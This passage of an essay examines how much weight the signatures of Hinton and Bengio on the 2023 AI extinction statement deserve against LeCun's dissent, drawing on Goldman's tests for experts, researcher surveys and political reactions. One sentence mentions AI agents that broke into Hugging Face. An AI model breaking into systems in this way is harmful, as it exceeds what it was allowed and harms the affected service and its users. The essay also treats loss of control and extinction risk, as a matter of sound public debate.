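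LeCun's position has changed the least of the three. He left Meta and became executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which has raised over $1 billion. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is building world models for industry. In May 2026, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, he called talk of extinction "extremely destructive" and said it had left some high-school students depressed. He also said AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning" and would not lead to human-level AI "for quite a while". In October he told Forlini he did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

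### How LeCun's 2023 premise has aged

In his original response, LeCun argued that AI was too limited for its safety to be an urgent subject. AI is clearly no longer that limited in two fields, one of which is software. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that this length had risen from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

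The other is research mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI posted manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics for more than a century.

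LeCun has adjusted his position accordingly. In Seoul, six days after OpenAI posted the manuscripts, he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Those exceptions are a large concession, because he had called AI bad at reasoning in May.

His theory can partly account for them. He told Manyika that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can generate many attempts, learn which ones work and improve without a human judge. Most questions about the world have no such automatic test. But he also said that systems which search through many candidate answers are "no longer pure LLMs". If no successful system built around a language model counts as a pure LLM, his prediction that LLMs are a dead end is very hard to disprove.

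LeCun still sees the gap he illustrated with the dishwasher. In the Manyika conversation, he said that current AI does not "come close" to animals and humans in understanding the physical world and planning. In Seoul, he said that robots would need a completely new kind of AI to do things nobody had trained them to do. AI's success in mathematics doesn't refute this, because writing a proof doesn't require understanding the physical world.

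Physical understanding may not be the right test of danger. On Newsnight, Hinton mentioned cyberattacks and AI-designed lethal viruses as ways a disaster might happen. A cyberattack doesn't require the ability to handle physical objects, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face presumably lacked it. Making a virus does require laboratory work, but a person could do that by following an AI system's instructions.

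In 2023 LeCun was writing about the safety of superhuman AI. He can still call that discussion premature if he thinks nobody knows how such AI will be designed. But by October 2026 he was criticising AI laboratories for failing to contain systems that he considers less intelligent than a dog.

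## How much should the two signatures count?

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all helped to invent the technology they disagree about, so a reader from outside computer science can't settle the matter by trusting the expert over the amateur. The reader has to judge how much weight to give each man's opinion on this subject.

### What the Turing Award certifies

The award citation, reprinted in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), covers only technical work on neural networks. The award is a good reason to believe any of the three winners when they explain how a network learns or what current systems cannot do.

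A forecast of extinction needs more than that, because it depends on systems nobody has built yet, on whether companies will hold back a product they suspect is dangerous, and on how quickly governments and the public react when something goes wrong. The prize committee did not assess anyone's judgment on these questions. Hinton's later Nobel Prize was also for work on neural networks, so it isn't evidence of that judgment either.

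Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University professor whose work on machine translation helped lead to the design behind ChatGPT, made a similar point in an interview with VentureBeat soon after the statement. Cho knows all three men, and Bengio once supervised him. He said he had "immense respect" for them but objected to the media's "hero scientist" story about Hinton and Bengio, because thousands of people had developed AI over decades. He also argued that any such forecast mixes a guess about what will happen with a personal judgement of how bad each outcome would be. He included himself in the criticism, saying, "My authority is not well-calibrated." A researcher's fame is not evidence that their forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.

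Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, also disagreed with signatories he respected. A week after the statement, he wrote in *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023) that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". But he felt obliged to keep an open mind because he had high regard for some of those who did see a risk, and he arranged to talk to people who might explain it. This seems about the right response to the two signatures, which are a good reason to look for the argument but don't replace it.

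The signatures do refute the claim that only people outside the field worry about extinction. Hinton and Bengio are not the only insiders who worry about it. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported this estimate from a senior researcher at the company, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns.

### Goldman's five tests

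The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), proposed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track record.

Credentials can't separate the three men, since they share the same prize for the same body of work.

Novices find it hard to judge arguments directly because many of the premises are technical. Goldman suggests watching whether one expert keeps answering the other's points and gets no answer in return. None of the three has won outright by that test. But some of their premises are not technical. Bengio's point about the race between companies, for example, is about business, and LeCun's Turing Award gives him no advantage in answering it.

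Goldman thinks track record may be the best test of an expert. An ordinary person today can't check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day can. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about the subject. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all passed one famous test of this kind by backing neural networks when others mocked the idea, as TIME recalls of LeCun. Their record on the speed of AI progress is worse. Hinton and Bengio have both had to shorten their estimates drastically, and the language models that LeCun called a passing fad in 2023 are still in use.

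Nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction. No one would be left to check a prediction that came true, and if humanity survives the next ten years, that won't refute someone who put the danger at 10%.

### Do two signatures count twice?

Most headlines relied on the test of agreement, because they presented two famous names, or several hundred experts, as stronger evidence than one expert. Goldman uses probability theory to show when this is justified.

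Let H be the hypothesis that AI poses a serious risk of extinction. On learning that Hinton believes H, a reader should multiply the odds of H by this ratio:

P(Hinton believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(Hinton believes H, if H is false)

On learning that Bengio believes it too, the reader should multiply again by a second ratio:

P(Bengio believes H, if Hinton does and H is true) ÷ P(Bengio believes H, if Hinton does and H is false)

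Suppose, for illustration, that each man is twice as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. If they made up their minds independently, their two beliefs together multiply the odds of H by four. If Bengio would have followed Hinton either way, his belief adds nothing, and the odds only double. Someone who follows a colleague just 80% of the time also adds nothing, if that rate is the same whether the colleague is right or wrong.

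Bengio signed the March 2023 pause letter before Hinton left Google, and the two men reached their similar timelines separately, so Bengio was clearly not copying Hinton's public stance. But they have worked together for decades and seen the same results, so they could easily share a mistake. Bengio's signature adds some evidence to Hinton's, though probably less than a fully independent opinion would.

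LeCun once worked under Hinton, and Cho under Bengio, yet both reject their former supervisors' conclusion. Researchers in this circle evidently do not just follow their teachers, so agreement between any two of them is slightly more informative.

### Who had something to gain?

Goldman's remaining test, which concerns interests, does separate the three men, at least as they stood in 2023. He cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The company-funded researchers needn't have lied, because an interest can bias an honest person's judgement.

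LeCun worked for Meta, which stood to lose from strict AI rules and limits on publishing models openly. Bengio was at a university, and Hinton had just quit his job at Google. In October 2023, Ng told the Australian Financial Review that Big Tech was "lying" about some AI risks to shut down competition, VentureBeat reported. Hinton replied that his departure from Google "so that I could speak freely" did not fit this "conspiracy theory", according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

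The contrast has since become less sharp. Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit for developing the goal-free AI he favours, with $30 million in funding, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. Donors are more likely to fund it if they fear the AI that companies are building now. LeCun's company, which has raised over 30 times as much, can attract investors more easily if they think language models are a dead end. Hinton has the least obvious financial stake. This is a reason to give LeCun's assurance a little less weight than Hinton's warning when neither comes with an argument, though it doesn't make anybody's argument wrong.

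Hinton answered Ng well on his own behalf, but his answer doesn't apply to Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who were running AI companies when they signed. Critics suspected them of warning that AI might end the world in order to advertise how powerful their products were and to encourage costly regulation, which hurts small competitors and open-source projects more than rich companies.

Their later conduct fits more than one explanation. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman and Hassabis backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went further and proposed that governments should be able to block risky training. A company that only wanted publicity would hardly ask for that. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which is also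 Ng's charge, and a company near the front could profit from rules that keep companies in their current positions. The race also continued, and on 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth new model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Readers should discount the company heads' signatures somewhat, but the same discount doesn't apply to the two professors at the top of the list.

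### What other AI researchers think

Surveys can show whether Hinton and Bengio are typical of their field. In the best-known one, from October 2023, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. Different groups answered slightly different questions about the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". This wording is broader than the CAIS sentence, which mentions only extinction.

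The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described the resulting headlines as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. A median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so it doesn't show a shared opinion or how many people are worried.

If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%, the median is 5%, but the highest answer pulls the mean up to 16.2%. Two of the five, or 40%, put the chance at 10% or more. The real answers were similarly distributed. For the most widely asked wording, the 2024 version of the paper gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Depending on the question about such outcomes, between 38% and 51% of respondents chose 10% or more.

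Hinton's 10% to 20% is therefore above the median but far from eccentric. LeCun's view isn't eccentric either, since half of the respondents to that wording gave 5% or less.

These estimates are less reliable than their decimal places make them look. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research and "not AI forecasting". In 2023 the respondents placed solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, among the most distant of 39 tasks for AI. Three years later, AI helped to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. The wording of a question also matters. In a related experiment that the paper cites, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked.

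Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example. Before a Harvard event on AI existential risk, the audience answered nearly the same question, and their mean estimate was 50.5%.

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. The team did not ask for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they argue that such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future.

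This 3% is compatible with the 5% from AI Impacts because the two figures measure different things. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. The AI Impacts respondents seem to have felt this way, since 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The London team also counted worries about "alignment and control" separately, at 4%, although losing control of AI is central to Hinton's fear.

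AI Impacts answered the criticism in its *FAQ*, which puts the London survey's response rate at 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that includes everyone who started the questionnaire. Their final sample of 4,260 is about 4% of the 99,516 people they invited. Neither survey can rule out that the majority who didn't respond think differently.

A much smaller survey came closer to the CAIS statement's question of whether the risk deserves attention. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those contacted. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two views are compatible, and at least a fifth of respondents must have held both, a position that the headlines about godfathers leave out.

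Field also found that the least concerned experts knew least about the arguments. Nearly two thirds of respondents had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea behind Hinton's argument about subgoals. Perhaps many sceptics would worry more if they knew the argument, or perhaps people who already worry are more likely to read about it. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

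The newest survey suggests that opinion has moved towards caution. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only about 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions and samples differ, so the size of the change is uncertain.

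### What the warning did

Politicians responded quickly. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said within days that his government was "looking very carefully at this". He quoted the sentence in a speech that October, while telling people not to lose sleep over the risk. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023. Both leaders attributed it to hundreds of experts and did not single out Hinton or Bengio, so the length of the list probably mattered as much as the names at the top.

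Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled American adults online on 2 and 3 June 2023. According to its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, mentioned by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other priorities mattered more, especially climate change. The poll can't show that the statement persuaded anybody, because nobody had asked the same question before the statement came out.

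Agreeing with a sentence in a poll is easy, and voters have not treated AI as the priority that the sentence calls for. In a survey of 3,008 registered American voters that ended in early June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all respondents ranked AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that by September, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

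Cho had complained that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room", drawing attention away from the harms AI was already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout. This is good evidence against the complaint as it applies to the public. It doesn't cover Ng's version, which was about legislators, who have limited time to write laws.

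### The nickname on both sides

In 2026, headline writers used "godfather" for men who disagreed about the dangers of AI. In Ma's headline the "Godfather of AI" explained how humanity could end, and in Kennedy's a "godfather" warned of an AI Chernobyl. Both were Hinton. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, which *Fortune* republished that year, used "AI godfather" for Bengio as he warned of extinction. But the AI "godfather" in Forlini's headline was LeCun, who had "zero concerns" about extinction. The nickname is equally accurate in all four, so it gives readers no reason to believe one of these men over another.
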